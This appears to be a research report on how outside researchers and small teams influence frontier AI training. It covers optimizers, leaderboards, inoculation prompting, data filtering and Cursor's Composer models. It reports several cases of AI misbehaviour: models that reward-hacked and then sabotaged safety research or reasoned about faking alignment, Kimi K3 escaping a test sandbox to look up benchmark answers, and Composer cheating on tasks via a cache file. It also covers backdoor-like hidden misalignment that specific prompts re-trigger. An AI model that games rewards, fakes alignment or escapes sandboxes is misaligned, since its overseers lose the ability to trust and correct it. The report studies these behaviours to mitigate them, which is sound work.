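DeepSeek invented GRPO itself, but it credits on-policy distillation to outside work, including a 2025 post from Thinking Machines. Although Thinking Machines is not a small actor, the credit shows developers adopting each other's published methods within a year. An outside method can thus spread widely and still be influential for only two or three years before another replaces it.

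### Muon, which needed no open weights

Keller Jordan introduced Muon in October 2024 in the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small GPT-style model from random parameters to a fixed loss in the least time. Competitors need the public code and data but not a downloaded model.

Ordinary optimizers such as AdamW adjust each parameter separately, while Muon updates a weight matrix as a whole. It takes a running average of the gradients, which is usually strong in a few directions and weak in the others, and makes it equally strong in every direction. If the average has strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 along three directions, Muon's update has a strength of about 1 along each. Muon therefore also trains the matrix in directions where AdamW would barely change it.

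Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) report in *Muon optimizer* that, in tests on a 124-million-parameter model, Muon extracts over 30% more from each training example and adds less than 3% to the running time. They also used it to train a model that matched the largest GPT-2 for $175. Muon needs less memory than Adam because it stores one running average per parameter instead of two.

The speedrun guards against badly tuned baselines because a new optimizer has to beat a record set by rivals who tuned their own runs as hard as they could. Jordan has said, "I only trust speedruns." The blogger varunneal, who quotes him, notes that the record has since fallen from 45 minutes to about 2.2 minutes, partly because of refinements to Muon.

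Moonshot first tried Muon on Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, and needed two changes to make it work at that size. It then estimated that Muon was about twice as efficient as AdamW. In a later test with 53 billion parameters, some dot products between queries and keys grew past 1,000, which can wreck a training run. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a fix called QK-Clip, which shrinks the matrices responsible whenever a dot product exceeds 100. With QK-Clip, K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike.

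By the usual formula, K2's pretraining took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost $4 million at the rates used for earlier estimates. If the twofold gain held, Muon saved Moonshot roughly $4 million. The twofold figure comes from runs with much less text per parameter than K2 had, so the true saving could be quite different. DeepSeek has since used Muon for most of V4, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 as adopters too.

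Muon is related to Shampoo, an optimizer that Google researchers published in 2018 and that also treats each matrix as a whole. Jordan's team acknowledges the connection. But Shampoo didn't become the standard for language models in the years that followed, so the speedrunners' simpler version, which needs less compute, probably made a real difference to adoption.

Like OpenClaw, Muon shows that a small team can influence large developers without open weights. Open weights matter more for methods like YaRN, which repair or extend existing models.

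All three methods were also easy to try. YaRN requires no changes to the attention code, DPO replaces reinforcement learning with fine-tuning, and, according to Jordan's instructions, switching from AdamW to Muon should require retuning only the learning rate. An engineer at a large developer can test such a method in a day or two. The developer can then pay to fix problems that appear only at scale, as Moonshot did with QK-Clip.

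Outsiders may not keep their advantage in this kind of cheap search. Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing, used AI agents on the speedrun's optimizer task. The agents did about 10,000 runs over about 14,000 H200-hours and reached the target in 2,930 training steps, against 2,990 for the best human entry. This 2% improvement cost at least $28,000, which is poor value compared with Muon. But a frontier developer could run the same search on a hundred times the hardware without waiting for outside contributions.

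### Vicuna and Chatbot Arena

A benchmark can influence developers without entering their training code. The best example is Chatbot Arena, which came from the makers of Vicuna, the $300 LLaMA fine-tune that Sernau cited in his memo to Google. The makers, mostly students at Berkeley and other universities, had used GPT-4 to judge Vicuna and knew this was unsatisfactory. In May 2023 they opened Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Vicuna topped the first ranking, which covered only open models.

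The Arena turns votes into ratings with the same Bradley–Terry model that underlies DPO. The chance that model A beats model B is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the votes, and a lead of 20 points means winning 53%.

Within about a year, developers were treating the ranking as a contest. OpenAI tested GPT-4o there under a false name before releasing it in May 2024, and Google cited Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead when it announced the model in March 2025. The Kimi Team reported in the introduction to its technical report that K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models. That ranking was based on just over 3,000 votes, which leaves a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

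This is outcome (b), because outsiders changed what frontier developers test, though it is less clear whether they improved it. Voters reward answers that look good to them, and raters in Gudibande's earlier imitation study were easily misled by confident prose that contained mistakes.

In April 2025, Shivalika Singh and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena's rankings had become unfair. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models in the weeks before Llama 4's release, and that developers could choose to publish only their best score. If 27 equally good versions each get 3,000 votes, the top scorer will land about 13 points above its true rating on average, by chance alone. Real differences between versions would raise the top score further.

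They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. Developers can train on these conversations, and in the study's experiments doing so raised a model's win rate on similar questions by as much as 112%. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis but didn't deny that private testing took place. They said it was open to every developer, but a small team rarely has 27 versions of a model to enter.

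The Arena is no longer a small actor. It became a company in 2025, began selling evaluations to developers, and by January 2026 investors valued it at $1.7 billion. It now earns money from companies whose models it ranks, which gives it a reason to keep them happy. Its early history is more encouraging for funders, because a group of students influenced how the richest companies in the field measured themselves by running a website and asking strangers to vote, which cost very little.

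### What citation counts add

Four success stories can't show how common success is. Studies of citations cover far more papers, but they measure influence only loosely.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five large AI companies with six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. After dividing the credit for joint papers, it counted 1,527 company papers with 119,845 citations, an average of 78 per paper, and 3,578 university papers with 78,858 citations, an average of 22. The universities still received 40% of all the citations counted. These include citations from everyone, so they don't show what frontier developers read.

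Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, analyzed citations in about 49,800 conference papers. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers became highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. Gnewuch and Ruas describe industry-funded research as increasingly insular, but the effect is small. Industry-funded papers cite other industry-funded papers about 2% more often than other papers do.

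*Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) compared the methods, tools and datasets named in language research papers from universities and companies between 2000 and 2022. The two groups' papers became more alike, especially after big technical changes, and ideas flowed more evenly between them. Universities had been the dominant source of ideas, so the more even flow partly reflects a decline in their relative influence.

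These findings are compatible, since a company can cite other companies slightly more and still work on the same problems as universities. More importantly, both datasets stop in 2022, just before LLaMA leaked, so they can't show whether open weights changed anything.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers about 6,500 papers on large general-purpose models from 2022 to 2024. Universities produced 4,851 of them and companies 1,425, and LLaMA was the model researchers used most. The median accepted paper used four GPUs. In a survey of authors, the median project took 123 days, so running four GPUs nonstop for that long at $2 per GPU-hour would cost about $24,000. The true figure is uncertain because only about one in six papers gave its number of GPUs, and when the researchers could check, 46% of authors said they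 had used more than they had reported.

Small budgets are normal in published AI research. Papers from institutions with more computing power attracted more citations, but that may be partly because rich institutions also have famous names and large networks of colleagues.

### What a developer's silence is worth

Nearly all the uptake described here comes from companies that release weights. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Meta and Mistral publish technical reports with their models, and OpenAI named YaRN in the model card for its open-weight family. Whether GPT-6 Astra uses YaRN is not publicly known. Barnett's catalogue of pretraining innovations has the same gap in its coverage of closed models.

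Strauss and colleagues counted only 64 papers from OpenAI and 62 from Anthropic in more than five years, and report that companies increasingly keep their findings internal. Closed developers sometimes disclose a method they use, as Anthropic did with a safety-training method called inoculation prompting. But their published descriptions of ordinary training usually don't name the optimizer. Even the model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models, omits it from the pretraining section.

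A closed developer's silence about an outside method is weak evidence that it doesn't use the method. Suppose, hypothetically, that there is a 50% chance that the developer uses it, and that a closed developer using it would mention it 5% of the time. If the developer says nothing, the chance that it uses the method drops only to 49%. For an open developer that would mention it 80% of the time, silence lowers the chance from 50% to 17%. The fact that Anthropic has never credited Muon is therefore almost no evidence that it doesn't use Muon, though there is no evidence that it does either.

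Keller Jordan joined OpenAI soon after publishing his optimizer, Muon. Someone there has probably tried it, but OpenAI hasn't said whether it uses Muon.

DeepSeek and Moonshot arguably aren't frontier developers, and DeepSeek itself put V4's reasoning three to six months behind the best closed models. By that standard, the only firm evidence that a frontier developer has adopted a training method is OpenAI's use of YaRN, in a model weaker than its best. Closed companies have probably adopted more than anyone can prove, because their engineers can also read Moonshot's report, which contains a free large-scale test of Muon and the fix for its main fault.

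The open developers are therefore the most promising first audience for a small team. They have the hardware to test a method at a scale the team cannot afford, and they are likely to publish what they find.

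## Changing how frontier developers train for safety

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had begun training Claude with inoculation prompting, which keeps a model from learning unwanted behavior from flawed training data. The technique was developed from an experiment that people outside the company had published nine months earlier.

### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

In February 2025, Jan Betley and seven colleagues, from the nonprofit Truthful AI and several other groups, fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of Python coding help. In each example, a user asked for ordinary code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw that it didn't mention.

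The team then asked the models questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck. After this training, GPT-4o sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts. On eight chosen questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned (roughly, malicious or hostile to people), while the original GPT-4o gave none. Betley's team called this effect emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations.

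GPT-4o is a closed model, so the team trained it through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. Customers upload examples and can then query the altered model, but they never get its weights. The team also repeated the experiment on open-weight models. Of these, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct showed the strongest effect, but in only about one answer in twenty. If the examples averaged 500 tokens, training the Qwen model on all 6,000 would take 24 minutes on one card and cost less than a dollar at the rates used in earlier estimates.

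Betley and colleagues ran two controls. The first paired the same requests with secure code. The second kept the insecure code unchanged but rewrote the requests so that users asked for it, for example to show students in a security course what to look for. Models trained on either dataset behaved normally on the unrelated questions.

The insecure code therefore can't have caused the misbehaviour on its own. The team suggested that the difference lay in what the code implied about the assistant. Someone who slips a flaw into a stranger's program looks malicious, but a helpful person would write the same code for a teacher who asked for it. On this account, fine-tuning on the first kind of example pushes the model towards a generally malicious character, which also affects its answers about money or medicine.

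### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

In October 2025, two teams presented a training method that works like this control. Daniel Tan, a co-author of the February paper, led one of them. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes adding a sentence requesting the unwanted behaviour to each training example, then leaving that sentence out when the model is in use.

The simplest demonstration used maths problems answered in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English, though still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model often answered in Spanish but without the capitals.

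The training loss helps to explain this. Training raises a word's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. Suppose the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 1% without the instruction and 90% with it. The instruction then reduces 1 − p from 0.99 to 0.10, so training does little to make Spanish the model's default. The instruction doesn't make capitals more likely, so the model learns to use them as usual.

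To reduce emergent misalignment, Tan's team used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." It almost eliminated the broad misbehaviour caused by three datasets, including the insecure code, and the models still learned the narrow task. A similar-looking prompt that didn't mention flawed code did not have this effect. The team argued that Betley's requests from teachers had worked for the same reason.

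The other team, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), tested the method on four tasks using small open-weight models. Their separate paper has a title that also begins with *Inoculation Prompting*.

| Model | Unwanted behaviour in the training data | What the added instruction requested |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B and Mixtral | Code that passes only the visible test | Code that works only on that test |
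| Llama 3 8B | Higher scores for restaurant reviews that mention ambiance | Higher scores for those reviews |
| Gemma 2B | Agreeing with the user's solution to a maths problem | Behaving as if the solution is correct |
| Qwen 2 7B | Abusive replies to Reddit posts | A mean and disrespectful reply |

The method reduced the unwanted behaviour in every task without much harm to the skill being taught. In the coding task, the Qwen model trained only on cheating solutions, yet with two of the four instructions it wrote more correct programs than before training.

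Wichers and colleagues also found that developers can choose an instruction with little compute by trying several on the untrained model and keeping the one that produces the most bad behaviour. The correlation between how much bad behaviour an instruction produced and how well it worked as an inoculation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. Wording still mattered in ways that are hard to predict. For example, telling Gemma to "behave as if" the user was right worked far better than telling it to "respond as if" they were.

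The two projects had different ties to Anthropic. Tan and most of his co-authors were at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit. They list grants from Open Philanthropy, Foresight and the Cooperative AI Foundation, but none from Anthropic. They do thank Samuel Marks, who works at Anthropic, for comments. Wichers and Ebtekar did their work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, which supports outside researchers, and Marks and another Anthropic employee advised them. When the teams discovered they were testing the same idea, Tan suggested the name.

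### What Anthropic and OpenAI did with it

Both October papers covered only fine-tuning on examples. Frontier developers also rely on reinforcement learning, in which models often find ways to earn the reward without doing the task, known as reward hacking. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reward hacking could also cause emergent misalignment.

They trained a model on coding tasks from Claude's training until it learned to cheat on the tests. Like Betley's models, it then misbehaved well beyond coding. It sabotaged AI safety research, and half of its answers to simple questions, such as what its goals were, included reasoning about pretending to be aligned.

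Adding a line to the training prompt that presented cheating as acceptable reduced this misalignment by 75 to 90%, even though the model still cheated. Bluntly asking the model to cheat at every opportunity also taught it to cheat more often. Telling the model instead that its task was just to make the grading script pass prevented the misalignment equally well. Anthropic recommended this milder wording to other developers and said it had already started using the technique to train Claude.

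This is outcome (a), the adoption of an outside method, and the evidence is unusually good because a closed frontier developer itself named the technique. The developer did not say which Claude models were trained this way or how much the training affected them.

How much credit outsiders deserve is less clear. Anthropic employees had advised one of the two October projects, so the company was partly adopting its own idea. Because two teams reached that idea at the same time, Anthropic would probably have had it by the end of 2025 even without Tan. Anthropic would have had more trouble doing without Betley's discovery. It might have found the same effect by chance while studying reward hacking, but its researchers knew what to look for from the February paper, which also included a control in which the problem disappeared.

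OpenAI had responded sooner, in June 2025, with *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues), which credits Betley's team with the discovery and extends it. Wang's team wrote 6,000 requests in each of eight fields, from health to car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice. Bad advice in every field produced broad misalignment, as did reinforcement learning that rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers.

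The OpenAI team then examined GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. Out of 2.1 million components, they identified ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. Strengthening the most important one, a "toxic persona", made the ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the damaged versions behave better. Fine-tuning a damaged model on 200 harmless examples also stopped it misbehaving in their test.

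Wang and colleagues suggested monitoring such components during training as an early warning. If OpenAI did so routinely, that would be outcome (b), a change in what a developer tests for. The paper documents only that Betley's work changed what some OpenAI researchers studied and supplied 44 of their test prompts.

Open weights played a supporting role in this work. Betley and Tan got their main results from closed models through a paid service, but such services can refuse a job. When one of inoculation prompting's inventors tried a variation that described cheating as undesirable, OpenAI's service blocked the training file as unsafe, and the experiment went ahead on open-weight models instead.

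Open weights also let university researchers study a model's internals, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues at the University of Bonn examined four open-weight models. Strengthening a single internal component made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of answers. The researchers then searched a million web documents from a public pretraining dataset for text that activated these components, and found many stories about villains and domination. This adds to OpenAI's paper, which had left open where the components came from.

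### Where inoculation fails

The most important criticism of the method came partly from its inventors. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), which Tan co-wrote, found that inoculated models can still misbehave when a prompt resembles their training data.

They began with the original control, in which models are trained on insecure code that users had asked for. GPT-4.1 trained this way gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but the rate rose to 7.1% when they added a note about preparing class materials to the same questions. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the note. The effect hardly appeared in GPT-4o, at 0.3%, so Betley's original conclusion about that model mostly stands.

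Inoculated models had a similar weakness. After training with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers even under harmless instructions such as "You are a truthful assistant." In another experiment, the team mixed 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography into 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers to questions in the same format. The team then trained ten inoculated copies with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. This suppressed the behaviour in nine of them, but it returned almost every time the instruction was restored. Even an instruction never to adopt an unexpected character often triggered it.

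Mixing harmless data into the training set is another remedy that can hide the problem. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation passed the standard test, with less than 0.4% misaligned answers. When the researchers asked it to format its answers as Python text, the rate was 22.3%. OpenAI's remedy of further training on harmless examples held up better. After 10,000 examples, the same formatting request produced misaligned answers 0.41% of the time.

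These results may overstate the risk for Claude. Anthropic's reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, including its reasoning, whereas many of these experiments used answers from another source. To test whether the source matters, the team trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers. The inoculation prompt brought out misaligned replies 11.6% of the time when GPT-4.1 had written the answers itself, compared with 21.6% when Qwen had written them. But training Qwen3-32B on its own answers made no substantial difference, so this isn't a dependable fix.

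Later work supports the criticism. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves the method to an earlier stage of training and uses an invented word to mark the bad data. Every tested cue containing the word increased misalignment, and negating the instruction often failed to help. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that the suppressed behaviour returns more strongly the closer a prompt brings the model's internal activity to its state under the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicts which prompts are dangerous better than similarity in wording does, but measuring it requires access to that activity.

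Simple instructions also seem to fail on subtler cheating. In tests on more realistic examples of reward hacking, with models including Qwen3-32B and Kimi K2, a short request to cheat didn't prevent the misalignment. Only a long prompt similar to the one used to generate the data did. A developer that doesn't know in detail what is wrong with its data may therefore be unable to write an instruction that works.

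### Keeping dangerous material out of training

Another safety idea from outside the large companies is to remove dangerous material from a model's training data. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, including researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this in *Deep Ignorance* in August 2025. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, some of them on data filtered to remove text related to biological weapons.

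The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted as many as 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times more than models with safeguards added after pretraining. Their unrelated abilities didn't suffer. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or through a search tool. Pretraining each model on about 550 billion tokens would cost about $32,000 at the rates used earlier, which a well-funded nonprofit could afford. The team pretrained its own models instead of starting from a downloaded one, but the experiments matter most for open-weight releases, whose users can train safeguards away.

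Fourteen months later, Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the model's hacking ability had grown as Moonshot increased its post-training. The company traced this to security material in the general data used between pretraining and post-training and in the tasks used for reinforcement learning. It removed that material and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

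Moonshot measured the effect on an internal test in which a model must write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software. A version trained without the cuts succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model on 81%. The failure rate doubled, but the released model is still very capable. The original K3 had scored only 33.3%, according to Constantin, and DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, so someone looking for a better hacking model could download V4.1-Flash.

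The effect was probably small partly because the filtering came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, so it kept whatever K3 had learned. O'Brien's team had filtered the data from the start.

Neither Maier's close reading of the announcement nor Constantin's report mentions any credit to outside research, so the influence of *Deep Ignorance* on Moonshot is unproven. Other explanations are plausible. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, from the same month as *Deep Ignorance*, describes reusing data filters from GPT-4o, so a frontier developer was already filtering data. Moonshot was also under pressure. K3 had drawn scrutiny in August for escaping a test sandbox to find a benchmark's answers online, and AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports the cuts alongside wider concern about AI-powered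 attacks.

Because the weights are public, outsiders can still check how durable the cuts are. A team could fine-tune K3.1 Pro on security material and measure how quickly the lost ability returns, as O'Brien's team did with its own models. Training on 300 million tokens would cost $9,600 at Tinker's price, if Thinking Machines allowed it.

### When a developer's own agents do the research

Sceptics can reply that frontier developers don't need outsiders for safety research, because they have larger staffs and, increasingly, AI agents that can do it. The best evidence for this is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which appeared in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, used Claude Opus 4.8 to run agents they call automated alignment researchers.

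The agents worked on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. They experimented on open-weight models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, the work went like this:

1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five more each proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results.
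3. A monitor checked the code. It rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. The agents trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one card, and a separate program scored it.
5. They shared the results and started again, for up to 48 hours.

For comparison, the team paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20%. The agents' methods also worked on unseen tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

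The contest somewhat favored the agents, who could try again after seeing their scores, while the humans could not revise their ideas after submitting them. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, which inflates it somewhat. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved safety and passed the check for damage to other abilities, a problem that one round of revision might have fixed. The check was also loose. All ten of the agents' winning methods made the models worse at following detailed instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

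Even so, a small team that plans to improve a model's score on a known safety benchmark will probably find that a frontier developer can do it faster. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, it raised the model's alignment score to 65%, close to the released version's 72%.

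The same agents are cheap enough for outsiders such as university groups to use. Running five of them for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960, less than the $1,200 that one of the human researchers earned for eight hours of work. Five cards for the same period add $480 at $2 an hour each, and scoring the results costs extra. A university group could also afford an earlier project, in which nine of Anthropic's agents, at a cost of about $18,000, found a training method that recovered 97% of the performance lost by training without correct labels.

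The agents also depend on published research. When the team removed the literature survey from the work on sycophancy, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although this was a single run. On power-seeking, 95% of the agents' proposals used preference training, mostly Stanford's DPO. Outsiders who publish a good method may now influence a developer through its agents, and there may be no record of where the idea came from.

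Choosing the question matters more, because the agents need a benchmark to improve on. Chen's team lists unknown and rare failures as a weakness of the approach. Emergent misalignment had no benchmark before February 2025, because nobody had reason to suspect that training a model on insecure code would lead it to praise Nazis. Betley's team found the problem and wrote the questions that OpenAI and others then used to measure it. A small group with an unusual idea can still do this kind of work with a few dollars of fine-tuning.

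Developers also have an interest in finding that their own models are safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could persuade a company that a dangerous model is safe even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Outside checks are one protection against this. For example, researchers studying conditional misalignment found a hidden fault in inoculation, a method Anthropic was already using, but they found it in GPT-4.1 and open-weight models. Outsiders can try the same prompts on Claude, but without its weights they can't compare it with a copy trained without inoculation, so they would struggle to show that inoculation had caused any misbehaviour they found.

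## Building a product or public service on an open-weight model

Most people who adapt an open-weight model are trying to make something that works for their own customers, patients or listeners, not to influence Anthropic or OpenAI. The best-documented commercial case is Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Its maker based two models, Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

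Cursor had a business reason to train its own models. It sold access to Claude and GPT inside its editor while Anthropic and OpenAI sold competing tools, Claude Code and Codex. IDC (2026), a market research firm, pointed out that relying on rivals' models gave those rivals influence over Cursor's costs and release dates.

### From Kimi K2.5 to Composer

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains how the company chose its starting model. Cursor compared Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, ignoring their scores as coding agents because reinforcement learning would change those. It tested each model's knowledge of software libraries, how well it tracked a file through many edits, and how well it predicted Cursor's private code. DeepSeek did best on the last two. Kimi scored highest on knowledge, with 83.2% to DeepSeek's 68.9%, and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems,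 so Cursor chose Kimi.

The training went like this:

1. Cursor continued Kimi's pretraining on a large collection of text that was mostly code, first in passages of 32,000 tokens and then in passages of 256,000.
2. It fine-tuned the model briefly on coding tasks.
3. It ran RL on realistic coding jobs. Each attempt took place in its own virtual machine, with the tools a Cursor user's agent would have, connected to a shadow copy of Cursor's servers.
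4. Besides correct code, the software rewarded good coding style, and it penalised wasted effort, such as writing a to-do list and never finishing it.

Before the main run, Cursor tested continued pretraining on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. It gave three copies different amounts, then put them all through the same fine-tuning and RL. The copies that predicted code better after fine-tuning also got higher rewards in RL.

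Cursor also reports that RL raised both the average score and the best score from several attempts. This is some evidence that long RL runs on varied tasks can add something new, as others have replied to Yue's team.

According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for this model, which it released in May 2026. In one type of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model has to restore it and is scored on the program's own tests. The model sometimes cheated. In one case, it recovered a deleted function's signature by working out the format of a leftover cache file.

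Cursor also found a way to correct individual mistakes in very long runs. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point and records how the model's token probabilities change. It then trains the model towards those probabilities without the reminder. Cursor used Muon, the speedrunners' optimizer, for the continued pretraining, so Muon has reached commercial products as well as Chinese labs.

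### Scores and prices

The technical report gives these scores for Composer 2. Where there are two scores, the first comes from Cursor's scaffold and the second from the model's developer. The exception is Claude's first Terminal-Bench score, which comes from a public leaderboard.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 / 73.0 | 47.3 / 50.8 |
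| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 / 77.8 | 58.0 / 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 / 75.1 |

CursorBench somewhat favors Composer, because Cursor took the tasks from its own engineers' sessions and trained the model in the same scaffold. But its tasks are closer to real work than those in public benchmarks. The median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the two versions of SWE-bench that Cursor examined, and the requests are shorter and vaguer.

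Composer 2 cost $0.50 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written. *Cursor's new coding model rides on Kimi K2.5* lists Opus 4.6 at $5 and $25, and GPT-5.4 at $2.50 and $15. The basic version of Composer 2 was therefore a tenth of the price of Opus 4.6, but Cursor's default was a faster version that cost three times as much as the basic one, or about a third of the price of Opus 4.6.

Composer 2.5 came closer to the best closed models. Cursor reports 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, compared with 80.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 77.8% for GPT-5.5. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2.5 tied with Opus at about 69%, far behind GPT-5.5 at 82.7%.

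The testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its own comparison, which the newsletter The Batch reports in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Composer 2.5 scored 63 on the firm's coding agent index, behind Opus 4.7 at 67 and GPT-5.5 at 65, both at high effort settings. The average task cost $0.44 with Composer's fast version and $4.14 with Opus, so a customer who could accept a slightly weaker agent would save about 90% by choosing Composer over Opus.

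### What Cursor's share of the computing means

Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that only about a quarter of the computing used to make Composer 2 went into its base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). For Composer 2.5, Cursor puts its own share of the computing at 85%.

These shares measure training compute and don't show how much of the model's ability came from each company. Cursor did three-quarters of Composer 2's training, but Composer 2 beat Moonshot's own score for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual by only 0.7 points. It gained 25 points on CursorBench, so Cursor's training mostly improved the model at the kind of work Cursor's customers do.

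The technical report doesn't give the amount of computing or its cost, but the shares allow an estimate. Epoch AI's figure for Kimi K2.5 is 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about twice what K2's pretraining took, so it probably covers both K2 and the further training that produced K2.5. At the rates used for earlier estimates, Cursor's part works out as follows:

| Model | Base model's share | Cursor's added FLOP | Cost |
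|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 25% | 1.7 × 10^25 | $24 million |
| Composer 2.5 | 15% | 3.3 × 10^25 | $46 million |

Synopticon Research's *Moonshot Built the Engine. Cursor Sold the Car* (2026), an unsigned analysis, estimates the cost of Composer 2 at $26 million to $35 million. If Robinson's one-quarter figure covered only the training that turned K2 into K2.5, the cost would be about half the $24 million.

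The cost could also be much higher, because RL uses hardware inefficiently. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that RL gets 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed and pretraining 15% to 35%. If half of Cursor's added computing was RL at 10% and half was pretraining at 25%, Composer 2 would have cost about $68 million. Cursor's newer chips and low-precision arithmetic would lower that figure. Tens of millions of dollars is a reasonable guess.

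Developers also have to pay for failed experiments. Denain and Wu found that final training runs made up only 10% to 23% of research computing costs at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. If Cursor's share was similar, a $24 million run implies a total of $105 million to $250 million, which no small actor could pay.

By the same formula, the final training run of Kimi K2.5 cost about $8 million. Cursor reportedly had more than $2 billion in annual revenue by early 2026, so it could easily have afforded that run. Downloading the model mainly saved it the time, staff and failed experiments behind the run. A university group can't supply those or pay the $8 million, so open weights matter more to it than to Cursor.

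### The missing credit

Cursor launched Composer 2 on March 19, 2026, without naming Kimi. Within a day, a developer found a model name beginning "kimi-k2p5" in the program's network traffic. Kimi K2.5's licence requires very large commercial products to display the model's name prominently, so Cursor appeared to have broken the terms.

Moonshot defused the dispute by congratulating Cursor and saying that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks under "an authorized commercial partnership" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that it had been "a miss" not to mention Kimi from the start. The technical report, published days later, names Kimi K2.5 throughout.

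Without one curious developer, Composer 2 might have passed for a model Cursor built from scratch. Other companies may be selling adapted open models that nobody has identified, so a count of known cases of influence may be too low.

### From an open base to SpaceX

In April 2026, SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, gained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for the two companies' joint work. It completed the purchase on August 14. They were already training models together by then, and *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) reports the first result, from July.

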